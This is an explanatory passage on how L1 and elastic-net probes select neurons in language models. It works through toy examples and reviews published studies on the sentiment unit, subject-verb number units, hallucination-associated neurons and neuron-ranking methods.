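This example starts with 64 standardised, uncorrelated units. One of them, with activation a, carries the property, and the other 63 are unrelated to it. A rotation can mix these units into 64 new ones without losing information, and it can spread a evenly, so that each new unit contains a/8 plus a mixture of the other 63 original units. To recover a, the probe now needs a weight of 1/8 on every new unit. The contributions of a add up to 64 × 1/8 × a/8 = a, and the other terms cancel.

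Before the rotation, one weight was 1 and the other 63 were zero. Now all 64 have absolute value 1/8. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is still 1, since √(64 × 1/64) = 1, but the L1 norm (the sum of absolute weights) has risen from 1 to 64 × 1/8 = 8. The same predictions therefore incur an L1 penalty eight times as large, while the L2 penalty is unchanged.

The rotation also spreads the pull across the 64 new units. If the original unit had a starting pull of 0.10, each new unit has 0.10/8 = 0.0125. The original probe keeps one unit at both λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.02, while the rotated probe can keep all 64 at λ = 0.01 but keeps none at λ = 0.02.

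In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) proves that L2-regularised logistic regression is rotationally invariant, meaning that it makes the same predictions however one rotates the inputs, while the L1 version is not. L1's main advantage comes from this difference. If a few features suffice, the number of training examples L1 needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. For a rotationally invariant method, it can grow at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features, even if a single feature determines the label. In Ng's experiments with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, adding hundreds of irrelevant features hardly affected the L1 probe, while the L2 probe's error rate approached 50%, no better than guessing.

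So L1 works well when individual units encode the property. There is some reason to expect this in an LSTM, because the gates act on each unit separately. But the network also passes its activations on through weighted sums, which can extract a property from a combination of 64 units as easily as from one. A large group may only mean that the property is encoded as a weighted combination of many units.

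### Easy properties and mixed ones

When some units already predict a property well, the remaining errors are small, and so are the pulls of all the other units. In the toy table, with λ = 0.05, units 2 and 3 both start with a pull of −0.08, which exceeds λ in magnitude. The probe would select both if unit 1 were not in the table. When unit 1 is included, the probe gives it a weight of about 3.7, and the pulls of units 2 and 3 shrink to about −0.0005 and −0.037. Both are now smaller in magnitude than λ, so the probe selects only unit 1, and the group is smaller because it contains a better predictor.

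The extreme case is a standardised unit that takes one value on every full stop and a different value on all other words. With one full stop in every 24 words, this unit has a Δ of about 5, the largest possible at that base rate. At λ = 0.02, a probe that uses only this unit predicts a full stop with probability 0.90 on full stops and 0.004 on other words. A second unit with a Δ of 2 has a starting pull of 0.08, four times λ, but its pull drops to 0.008, below λ, once the first unit is in the fit.

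The error is now the same on all full stops and the same on all other words, so each unit's pull is proportional to its Δ. The perfect unit has the largest Δ and a pull of exactly λ. Every other unit, except an exact copy, has a smaller pull, so the probe keeps one unit, even if the other 499 together could also predict full stops very well.

A label that covers several categories has the opposite effect. Suppose that 15% of words are verbs, in four equally common forms, and that four units each switch on only for a different form. A probe for the past tense needs just one unit, but a probe for all verbs needs all four, because the past-tense unit doesn't reduce errors on the other three forms. Each unit has a starting pull of about 0.17 for the broad label, well above λ = 0.02, so all four can enter.

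A narrow label can also require more units than a broad one. If the network had a single unit for verbs in general, a probe for all verbs would need only that unit, but a probe for the past tense would need others to rule out the remaining verb forms. The count rises when the label doesn't match the categories that the units respond to.

### When the lasso finds the right variables

A group would be easier to interpret if L1 selection reliably found the variables that matter. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) assume that the outcome is a linear function of a few relevant variables plus noise. They show that whether the lasso selects exactly those variables as the amount of data grows depends almost entirely on what they call the Irrepresentable Condition.

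To check it, we use ordinary regression to predict each irrelevant variable from the relevant ones. We keep the sign of a coefficient if its relevant variable has a positive effect on the outcome, reverse it if the effect is negative, and add up the results. The total must be between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant variable.

Their simplest example has two independent relevant variables, x_1 and x_2, and an irrelevant one that overlaps with both:

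x_3 = ⅔x_1 + ⅔x_2 + ⅓ × noise

If the outcome is 2x_1 + 3x_2 plus noise, the total is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, and the condition fails. The starting pulls are 2 for x_1, 3 for x_2 and ⅔ × 2 + ⅔ × 3 ≈ 3.33 for x_3, so the irrelevant variable enters first. It can't drop out later either. If only x_1 and x_2 were selected, each would have a pull of λ, and x_3 would have a pull of ⅔λ + ⅔λ = 4/3 λ because it overlaps with both. That is above λ, so its weight could not be zero. Changing λ or collecting more data does not fix this.

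If the effect of x_1 is −2 instead of 2, the total is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0, so the two contributions to the pull of x_3 cancel. With a suitable λ, the lasso then drops x_3.

Correlated units can break the condition because each selected unit has a pull of λ, and a share of that pull carries over to every unit correlated with it. With a larger true group, there are more of these shares to add up. Zhao and Yu prove that the condition holds if no correlation is larger than some fixed fraction of 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant variables. The value of 1/(2q − 1) is 0.059 for 9 relevant units, 0.008 for 62 and 0.0013 for 372. The condition can still hold with larger correlations, but the proof no longer guarantees it. When Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for 256 variables, the condition held in 19.5% of them with 32 relevant variables and in none with 64 or more.

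These results are for linear regression. *Tuning parameter calibration for ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (2016) uses a version of the condition modified for logistic regression, and also states that selection can recover the relevant variables only if the correlations are small enough. *Honest variable selection in linear and logistic regression models* (2008) likewise replaces the correlations of the linear case with weighted ones.

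A more basic difficulty with applying the theory to hidden units is that it assumes some of the variables generated the outcome. In the translation study, CoreNLP produced the labels without access to the network's units, so there is no true group of verb units for the probe to recover. One could define the true group as the units with non-zero weights in the best unpenalised probe, but that would typically be all 500.

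### 372, 62 and 9 again

Sellam and colleagues do not report the base rates of their properties. With one full stop per sentence, full stops would be about 4% of the words. In ordinary English text, roughly 15% of words are verbs of any form and 3% are coordinating conjunctions. DeepBase can train the probes for all properties together as one combined model, so it is reasonable to guess that a single λ was used for all of them.

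Suppose the network represents the three properties equally strongly, meaning that the values of Δ across the 500 units follow the same normal distribution for each property, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.45. At λ = 0.02, 63 units then have enough starting pull for conjunctions and 364 for verbs, close to the published counts of 62 and 372. The standard deviation was chosen to match the conjunction count, but the verb count follows from the base rates. The calculation is only a rough guide to how many units a full fit would keep, because units lose pull as others enter. But the base rate alone could plausibly account for the whole difference between verbs and conjunctions.

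The same calculation gives 131 units for full stops, about twice as many as for conjunctions, because full stops are slightly more common. The published count is 9, which the calculation can't account for.

The ease of predicting full stops better explains that number. Even the untrained network's activations predicted full stops well, and in the trained network Sellam and colleagues found single units that tracked them. A few such units would leave the others little to add to the prediction. If the activations were standardised and the solver exact, a perfect full-stop unit would have reduced the count to one, so the count of nine suggests that no unit was perfect.

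The other explanations fit the two gaps to different degrees:

| Explanation | Verbs (372) against conjunctions (62) | Conjunctions (62) against full stops (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Fits if the label covers all verb forms | Does not fit, as full stops are probably at least as common |
| Ease | Fits, since "and", "or" and "but" make up most conjunctions | Fits, since the label nearly always means one symbol |
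| Mixed label | Fits if the label covers all verb forms | Fits loosely, as a few words against nearly always one symbol |
| Near-duplicates | Possible if conjunction units copy one another more | Possible if full-stop units copy one another more |
| Rotation | Possible if verbs are spread over more units | Plausible, as single units track full stops |
| Scale | Possible only without standardising | Possible only without standardising |

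The explanation for the gap depends on whether the count of 372 is for all verbs or for one of CoreNLP's six verb tags. A single tag might cover only about 3% of words, the same as conjunctions. If the count is for one tag, the base rate does not explain the gap, and the case for a mixed label is weaker too. Difficulty would then be the more natural explanation, because the probe would have to tell past tense from past participles, which often look the same in English.

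The published data aren't enough to decide between these explanations, and several may be true at once. A different refit of the same probes would test each one. Weighting the words so that every property has an effective base rate of one half would show how much of the gap between 372 and 62 is due to frequency. Fitting one probe per verb tag would test the mixed-label explanation. Refitting with an elastic net would test the near-duplicate explanation, by showing whether the full-stop group grows much more than the verb group. Finally, if a random rotation of the 500 units left the verb count about the same but raised the full-stop count from 9 to several hundred, the full-stop group would be small because full stops line up with individual units.

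## Small groups tested by intervention: the sentiment unit and the number units

The translation model's full-stop group may be small because individual units correspond to full stops. A more extreme example is a network trained on product reviews, in which one unit predicts whether a review is positive almost as well as all 4,096 units together. The researchers who found this unit also changed its value while the network was running, a test that Sellam and colleagues left to future work.

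### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next byte (in English text, usually one character) of 82 million Amazon reviews. The network is an LSTM variant with a single layer of 4,096 units, and they trained it without labels for positive and negative reviews. Each unit has a memory cell, whose value carries over from one character to the next. To get one row of numbers per text for the probe, Radford and colleagues ran the network over the whole text and took the final value of every cell, squashed to between −1 and 1.

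Radford and colleagues chose an L1 penalty because it worked better than a squared one when labelled texts were scarce. According to OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the probe used surprisingly few of the units. Radford and colleagues don't report how many, but one of them tracked sentiment closely. On film reviews from the website IMDB, a simple cut-off on this unit's value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. They took this as a sign that the one unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment.

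The two figures show only that the other 4,095 units add little once a probe already has the best one, not how well those units would do by themselves. In the earlier example of a perfect full-stop unit, the L1 probe likewise dropped the other 499 units even though together they could have predicted full stops very well.

Radford and colleagues also intervened on the sentiment unit. Their network can generate reviews by repeatedly predicting a character and taking it as the next input. The network produced positive reviews when they held the unit at 1 for every step, and negative reviews when they held it at −1. The negative reviews sometimes included a positive sentence, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

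The published evidence is a handful of random samples for each setting, without a score or a comparison with other units. The negative samples are more informative because a network trained mostly on praise would often write praise anyway. Still, the samples make it hard to doubt that the unit affects what the network writes.

Other training runs have produced a similar unit. João Carvalho, in a master's project at the University of Freiburg, trained a smaller LSTM of 2,048 units on about 65 million Amazon reviews and fitted an L1 probe to sentences from film reviews. The probe was right 84.8% of the time with all units and 80% with just one, unit 981. Its value was negative for positive reviews, the opposite of the original unit. Chance in training seems to determine such a unit's position and sign, but not whether one forms.

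### What the other 4,095 units carry

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, took the network that Radford and colleagues had released and trained new probes with and without the sentiment unit. These are their accuracies, in percent, on four sets of reviews:

| Units given to the probe | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
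|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

On every data set, the other 4,095 units together do better than the sentiment unit alone. Deleting the sentiment unit lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of short film-review sentences, deleting it raises accuracy by 0.11 points. Donnelly and Roegiest tested on 20% of the collection's roughly 9,600 sentences, so this gain amounts to about two sentences. Their suggestion that the unit hinders the probe there therefore seems too strong.

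They then drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units and trained a probe on each. Most of these probes were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone, which fell in the lower tail of the distribution. A random 100 of the 4,096 units would include the sentiment unit only 2.4% of the time, or in about 24 of the 1,000 groups, so its presence doesn't explain why most groups did better.

Each of the 100 units can be a weak predictor, because weak signals add up, as they did for the 400 full-stop units in the earlier example. If the units were independent and equally good, each would need to be right only about 55% of the time for all 100 together to reach 88.5% accuracy. Real units are correlated, so each would need to be somewhat better.

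Once an L1 probe has the sentiment unit, it is unlikely to select other units that carry sentiment. It may therefore select only one or a few units even if sentiment can be read from nearly any hundred.

The size of the group also depends on how researchers record the activations. Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each cell's value over the whole text instead of taking its final value. More units then had a large influence on the probe, although the network and the labels were the same. Accuracy fell from 91.76% to 88.03% on the Stanford sentences and rose slightly on the much longer IMDB reviews.

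Recording final values and recording averages measure different things. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, the accuracy of the final-value probe fell to 52.17%, while the probe on averages stayed at 89.13%. On IMDB, one added word made little difference, but ten lowered the final-value probe's accuracy to 50.30%. These probes used all the units, so the test isn't specific to the sentiment unit, but the results fit Radford and colleagues' description of a unit that tracks the sentiment of the text around the current character. "Is a positive review" may be a slightly wrong label for the unit, even though it works well on ordinary reviews.

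### Reading a property and needing a unit

The sentiment unit is sufficient for reading sentiment, because a probe that uses only this unit predicts sentiment well, losing about one to three points. It is not necessary for the probe, because a probe without it does not do much worse. Neither result shows whether the unit is necessary for the network, which would require testing whether the network's own predictions get worse when the unit is disabled.

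Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the probe's inputs but not from the network, so it was still active while the network read each review. Because the network is recurrent, the unit could have passed its information to many others before the probe received their values. The other 4,095 units might carry sentiment independently, or partly because the sentiment unit keeps supplying it.

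To tell these apart, one could hold the unit at zero while the network processes text, then fit a new probe to the remaining units. One could also measure how much worse the network predicts the next character. Neither paper reports either experiment.

Sentiment is easiest to read from this unit, and changing the unit changes the generated text, so "the sentiment unit" is a fair name as long as it isn't taken to mean that the network stores sentiment only there. It is unknown how much the network would lose without this unit.

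### Two units for subject-verb agreement

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found the number units by switching off units in a running network, without L1 selection or any other probe. These units are a useful comparison because the evidence that they matter comes from the network's output.

Lakretz and colleagues studied a network with two layers of 650 LSTM units, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word of a text. They tested whether it chose the right verb form in sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets", where the verb has to agree with "boy" although the plural noun "cars" stands right before it. The network was counted as correct if it gave "greets" a higher probability than "greet", so guessing would score 50%. They built 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

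They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test. Two units in the second layer stood out, numbers 776 and 988. Here is the network's accuracy in percent, where a dash means that it fell by less than 10%:

| Beginning of the sentence | All units working | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
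| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Without unit 988, the network was close to guessing when the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural. Removing unit 776 had a similar effect for plural subjects. No other unit consistently had such an effect on the difficult sentences. On a collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 had no effect of that size. Lakretz and colleagues say that their key findings held when they retrained the network from other random starting points.

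Removing either number unit causes more mistakes with only singular or only plural subjects. This rules out general damage, which should cause more mistakes with both. The way the units store number probably explains the difference. Unit 988 takes a strongly negative value after a singular subject and keeps it until the verb. After a plural subject, the gate that lets new information into its cell stays mostly closed, so the cell should hold little, and setting the unit to zero then changes little. The output weights of both units also fit this account, since they push singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions.

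Removing either unit did little harm in short sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", so Lakretz and colleagues looked for number information elsewhere. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of all the other units at the subject and tested it on the words that followed. They used only sentences in which the two nouns differ in number.

They scored the classifier by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen plural example above a randomly chosen singular one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. The AUC was high at the subject, stayed fairly high for the next few words, and dropped to zero around the second noun. The remaining units had switched to encoding the number of the latest noun. If they had stopped encoding number altogether, the AUC would have been near 0.5.

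Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range number units in the second layer. Each gave an AUC above 0.9 by itself while the network was reading the subject. Removing all ten, either alone or together with units 776 and 988, hurt agreement in the short sentences significantly more than removing random groups of the same size (they tried 1,000).

So at least twelve units carry grammatical number, but their roles differ. Ten units besides 776 and 988 would have been good candidates for an L1 probe trained on the activations at the subject, so the probe might well have left out those two, which the network depends on in long sentences. It would have been more likely to select them if the training examples came from just before the verb, after a noun of the other number. The choice of words at which activations are recorded could therefore change which units make up "the" number group,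 even if the network stays the same.

Lakretz and colleagues did use a probe to look for units that track sentence structure, because they wanted to know what determines when the number units store or replace a number. They fitted a linear regression with a squared penalty to predict how many phrases are open at each word, and it explained about 85% of the variation. They kept the units whose weights were more than three standard deviations from the mean.

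The probe's weights are hard to interpret when units are correlated, so Lakretz and colleagues also removed the whole group from the running network. In most of the difficult tests, this hurt agreement more than removing random groups did. The group the probe selected therefore mattered to the network, but they could explain the role of only one member, unit 1150. It stays active from the subject to the verb, and its connections to units 776 and 988 are strong and have the right sign to make them hold their values. The other units in the group showed no pattern that was easy to interpret.

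### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) later applied L1 selection and intervention together to much larger models. In *H-Neurons*, they looked for feed-forward neurons associated with hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They asked six language models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the answer. They then fitted an L1 logistic regression to these contributions and selected the neurons with positive weights.

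The regression selected between 0.01 and 0.35 neurons per thousand. Probes on these neurons detected wrong trivia answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, 14 to 20 percentage points above probes on the same number of random neurons. They mostly worked on other kinds of questions too, but for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, the selected neurons reached only 43.1%, compared with 50.6% for random ones.

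The share is tiny partly because of how Gao and colleagues set the penalty. They chose the strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy on trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. Suppressing a large group is more likely to damage the model, which lowers the second accuracy. In Gemma-3-4B, the selected share is about 35 of the 348,160 feed-forward neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeated the selection on the same model with stricter labelling and a fixed penalty, and found nine neurons in one run and ten in another.

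For the intervention, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They tested whether the models accepted false premises, believed misleading passages, gave up correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and followed harmful instructions. They call all four behaviours over-compliance. Over-compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 points for each increase of 1 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Going from 0 to 3 would add about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones. The rise was not always steady, and in Gemma-3-4B the tendency to give in to a doubtful user first grew and then shrank. They describe a comparison with random neurons for detection, but not for the scaling.

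These tests do not measure the property that the probe learned to detect. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) scaled neurons selected in a similar way and counted hallucinations directly. In three models, setting the neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points and tripling them changed it by 0.06, and neither change was statistically significant. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that changing selected neurons in four models answering medical questions was not meaningfully better than changing random ones.

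*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* presents its result as support for a causal role, but the accuracy figures don't fit that interpretation well. Setting the nine selected neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions by a small amount, from 49.6% to 47.2%. If these neurons drove hallucination, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Doubling them also lowered it slightly, to 49.0%, and with random neurons from the same layers it was 48.2%.

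Redundancy may be why the effects are so small. Of the 22 neurons in the same paper's three selected sets from Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. Vankadaru and colleagues found that 500 random neurons from a model's best layer detected hallucinations about as well as the best probe. Selected neurons were clearly better than random ones only in groups smaller than about 50. This is compatible with the large advantage that Gao and colleagues report, because most of their groups were such a small share of the model that a random group of the same size would contain few useful neurons.

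### What removal and amplification can show

If removing a group makes a particular behaviour much worse, and removing random groups of the same size does not, the network was relying on that group. Lakretz and colleagues have this kind of evidence for their number units. A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret. For example, if an output equals the larger of two activations, A and B, and both are 1, setting either to zero leaves the output at 1. Only removing both shows that the network uses them. Testing units one at a time, as Lakretz and colleagues did for all 1,300, can therefore miss units that have a backup.

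Amplification can reveal such a unit, because tripling A raises the output to 3. But it can also produce an effect that never occurs in normal use. A third unit, C, might add five times its activation to the output but be zero on all ordinary text. Removing C would then change nothing, while fixing it at 1 would raise the output by 5.

Radford and colleagues fixed their unit's value, so their experiment shows that the output responds to the unit, but not how much the unit contributes when the network generates text without intervention. Multiplying activations, as Gao and colleagues did, avoids the problem with C because an activation of zero stays at zero. Multiplication can still push neurons far outside their usual range, and Gao and colleagues suspect that this is why compliance sometimes dropped at higher factors.

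Both kinds of intervention can also change a behaviour just by damaging the model. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) suppresses and amplifies neurons associated with false citations. To guard against this problem, it also suppresses an equal number of random neurons in five separate trials and checks that the model still produces output in the required format, which it did at least 97% of the time in every condition.

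The comparison with random groups works best when the selected group is small. To test the nine full-stop units in the translation model, one could hold them at zero while the encoder runs and check whether the German sentences still end properly. Nine units chosen at random from the layer's 500 would make a good control, because they would include only 0.16 of the selected units on average. For the verb group, 372 random units would include about 277 of the selected 372 on average, and always at least 244. Removing either set of 372 would switch off about three quarters of the layer, and the translation would probably fail whichever units were removed.

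## Elastic-net ranking and the smallest sufficient set of neurons

Sellam and colleagues counted the weights that an L1 probe had left non-zero. Between 2018 and 2023, a group around Fahim Dalvi, Nadir Durrani and Hassan Sajjad at the Qatar Computing Research Institute instead used a probe to rank all of a network's neurons. They then looked for the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that could predict a property almost as well as the whole network. Many of their claims that one property is "localised" and another "distributed" are based on these counts.

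### Ranking neurons by their share of the weight

The ranking method, Linguistic Correlation Analysis, comes from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*. Its probe predicts all the labels of a task at once, for example every part of speech, instead of a single yes-or-no property. Each label l has its own list of weights θ_l, with one weight per neuron. The probability that a word with activations z has label l is

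p(l) = exp(θ_l·z) / (sum of exp(θ_m·z) over all labels m)

Training uses an elastic net, which combines an L1 penalty of strength λ_1 with a squared penalty of strength λ_2. The researchers used both because they expected some neurons to specialise in a property and others to encode it together in correlated groups. An L1 penalty alone may keep only one neuron from such a group. In practice the ranking stays close to that of a plain L1 probe. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, found that the two methods shared up to 64% of their top neurons in BERT, while a squared penalty alone shared at most 29% with any other method.

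In the 2018 study, both λ_1 and λ_2 were 0.00001. These penalties lowered the probe's accuracy on English parts of speech only slightly, from 94.0% to 93.4%. With such weak penalties and training by gradient descent, hardly any weight would reach exactly zero, so nearly every neuron would have a non-zero weight. The group of neurons was therefore chosen by the sizes of the weights.

For each label, they compute every neuron's share of the total absolute weight. They then choose a small percentage p and take, for each label, the fewest top neurons whose shares add up to at least p. These neurons go on a common list. They raise p step by step to 100% and append the new neurons each time. Here is an example with four neurons and two labels:

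| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Share | Weight for "verb" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% | −1.5 | 15% |
| B | −3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | 10% |
| C | 0.8 | 8% | 3.5 | 35% |
| D | 0.2 | 2% | 4.0 | 40% |

At p = 1%, A is enough for nouns and D for verbs, so these two rank first. C comes next, at 41%, when D's share is no longer enough for verbs. B comes last, at 61%, when A's share is no longer enough for nouns.

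Summing each neuron's absolute weights over both labels would put C (4.3) ahead of D (4.2), although D has the largest weight for verbs. The choice of ranking can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, kept 20% of BERT's neurons and set the rest to zero. A part-of-speech probe had 90.2% accuracy with the top neurons of the merged ranking, but only 67.9% with neurons chosen by the size of their weights.

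For each label, the 2018 study also counted the fewest neurons that hold 25% of the label's total weight. Months of the year needed a couple of neurons and full stops fewer than ten, while nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen. This count measures how evenly the probe spreads its weight. In the example, nouns and verbs each need one neuron at 25%, but at 50% nouns still need one and verbs need two. The squared penalty makes the weights of correlated neurons more even, so it can raise the count by itself.

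### Removing top and bottom neurons

The networks in the 2018 study were two-layer LSTMs. Some translated between languages, with 2,000 neurons in the encoder, and others predicted the next word. The group tested the ranking by masking, which means keeping the trained probe and setting all but the chosen neurons to zero. They also retrained a new probe on the chosen neurons alone. These are the accuracies for English parts of speech, in percent:

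| Neurons given to the probe | Translation model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| Top 10%, others masked | 69.8 | 54.2 |
| Bottom 10%, others masked | 15.8 | 18.4 |
| Top 10%, retrained | 89.1 | 85.8 |
| Bottom 10%, retrained | 80.6 | 62.4 |
| Top 20%, retrained | 91.2 | 89.4 |
| Bottom 20%, retrained | 87.2 | 79.2 |

The large gap under masking is almost inevitable, because the bottom neurons have the smallest weights and a probe left with only these can do little more than guess. Retraining is the more informative test. A probe retrained on the bottom tenth of the translation model's neurons still scores 80.6%, so low-ranked neurons can carry plenty of information.

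The study's baseline, which gives every word its most frequent tag without using a network, is right 91.6% of the time. Using all 2,000 neurons of the translation model improves on this by 1.9 points, but using only the top 20% gives slightly lower accuracy than the baseline. Most of the accuracy could therefore come from neurons that help to identify the word.

To see whether the network uses the top neurons, the researchers removed neurons from the translation model. For comparison, they also used a ranking that needs no labels, which orders neurons by their strongest correlation with any neuron in a separately trained model. Removing the top 50 neurons in this label-free ranking lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Removing the top neurons in the part-of-speech or semantic ranking did less damage than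 removing the top neurons in the label-free ranking, but more than removing its bottom neurons. The translation model evidently relies on some of the top part-of-speech and semantic neurons, but without a random order for comparison, it is hard to tell whether it relies on them more than on the average neuron.

### From a ranking to a count

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* turns the ranking into a count for a whole task:

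1. Train a probe on all neurons and record its accuracy.
2. Rank the neurons.
3. Retrain the probe on the top N.
4. Raise N by 1% of the network at a time until the accuracy is within δ percentage points of the full probe's.

The final N is the size of the smallest sufficient set. To show how it differs from the number of non-zero weights, we can return to the 400 independent units that each shift by 0.2 standard deviations at a full stop. Together, N of these units separate full stops from other words by 0.2√N standard deviations. If half the words in the data are full stops, the best probe on these N units is right with probability Φ(0.1√N), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. With all 400 units, the probe is right 97.7% of the time.

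With a weak enough penalty, an L1 probe keeps all 400 units. The smallest sufficient set has 367 units at δ = 0.5, 296 at δ = 2 and 212 at δ = 5. The number of non-zero weights depends on the penalty, while the size of the sufficient set depends on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to give up.

The set is the smallest only among those taken from the top of one ranking. Suppose ten identical neurons encode nouns, each with 10% of the noun weight, and verbs need two neurons, with 60% and 40% of the verb weight. Three neurons would be enough for both labels. But the second verb neuron enters the ranking only at p = 61%, after at least six noun neurons, so the search returns eight or nine. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, note that trying every combination of neurons is infeasible and that they look for only one sufficient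 set.

The group also automated the choice of penalties. They gave each pair (λ_1, λ_2) a score:

½ × (accuracy with the top 20% − accuracy with the bottom 20%) − ½ × (accuracy lost to the penalties)

This favours penalties that make the top and bottom of the ranking look as different as possible. The study then shows that the top 20% of neurons outperform the bottom 20% under masking, but part of that gap comes from this tuning.

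### Four pretrained models

The study applied the procedure to four language models. ELMo is a recurrent network and T-ELMo its transformer version, while BERT and XLNet are transformers with different training objectives. There were four tasks. Semantic tags mark categories of meaning, such as locations and organisations. Chunking marks where short phrases begin and continue. CCG supertags describe how each word combines with its neighbours, which comes close to a full grammatical analysis of the sentence. The table gives the size of the smallest sufficient set at δ = 0.5 and then at δ = 2:

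| Task | Labels | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 44 | 400; 250 | 400; 250 | 430; 215 | 368; 153 |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 400; 250 | 400; 400 | 716; 286 | 307; 307 |
| Chunking | 22 | 1,000; 600 | 1,000; 600 | 860; 430 | 983; 614 |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 1,500; 698 | 1,500; 734 | 2,365; 716 | 1,014; 675 |
| All neurons | | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |

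The choice of δ affects both the neuron counts and how the models compare. At δ = 0.5, T-ELMo needs far more neurons for CCG supertags than any other model, but at δ = 2 all four models need about 700. The additional 1,649 neurons T-ELMo uses at δ = 0.5 raise its accuracy from 89.8% to 91.4%.

The counts are also less precise than they look. For BERT, the search moves in steps of about 100 neurons. For semantic tags in XLNet, the study lists 400 neurons under both thresholds, but with accuracies of 92.6% and 90.9%. Unless this is a misprint, two probes on the same number of neurons can differ in accuracy by more than three times the stricter δ. When Durrani and colleagues loosened δ to 1 in 2023, BERT's sets for parts of speech and semantic tags grew from about 400 neurons to about 500, although a looser threshold should never require more neurons.

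The researchers conclude that complex tasks need more neurons than simple ones. Chunking needs more than part-of-speech tagging although it has only half as many labels, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. But the tasks also differed in their penalties. For BERT, λ_1 was 100 times weaker for CCG supertags than for parts of speech, and λ_2 was 10,000 times weaker. The order of the tasks also changes with the set-up. When Dalvi and colleagues used the same penalties for all tasks and required 97% of the full probe's accuracy, BERT needed 330 neurons for CCG supertags and 750 for chunking, the reverse of the order in the table.

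They also fine-tuned BERT, or trained it further, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Ten neurons were enough for this task, though it is hardly simpler than tagging nouns. Fine-tuning had probably concentrated the relevant information in a few neurons because it trained the network to give this answer.

For each task, the study counts how many neurons in the set belong to each label. Interjections, the word "to" and particles inside a phrase needed few neurons, while plural proper nouns, organisations and the beginnings of verb phrases needed many. "To" is easy to identify because it has its own tag, whereas the probe must distinguish plural proper nouns from both singular names and ordinary plurals.

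The threshold also works poorly for rare labels, because it applies to accuracy on all words together. Interjections make up far less than 0.5% of newspaper text, so a set of neurons could misclassify every one of them and still pass.

XLNet used fewer neurons per label than the other models, though its total for parts of speech was about the same. This is because its labels shared neurons less often. If each of 44 labels had 40 neurons in a set of 400, each neuron would serve 4.4 labels on average, whereas without sharing each label would have only about nine neurons. The researchers infer that XLNet's neurons are more exclusive to particular labels and BERT's more often serve several. The comparison between models is more convincing than the one between tasks, since the labels are the same and, for parts of speech, so are the penalties for BERT and XLNet.

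### Control tasks with random labels

A probe that has seen enough examples can learn which tag goes with which word, even if the network represents nothing about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a control task, in which each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs. In "She sings and dances.", "sings" might become a preposition and "and" a plural noun. The random tags are about as frequent as the real ones. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags.

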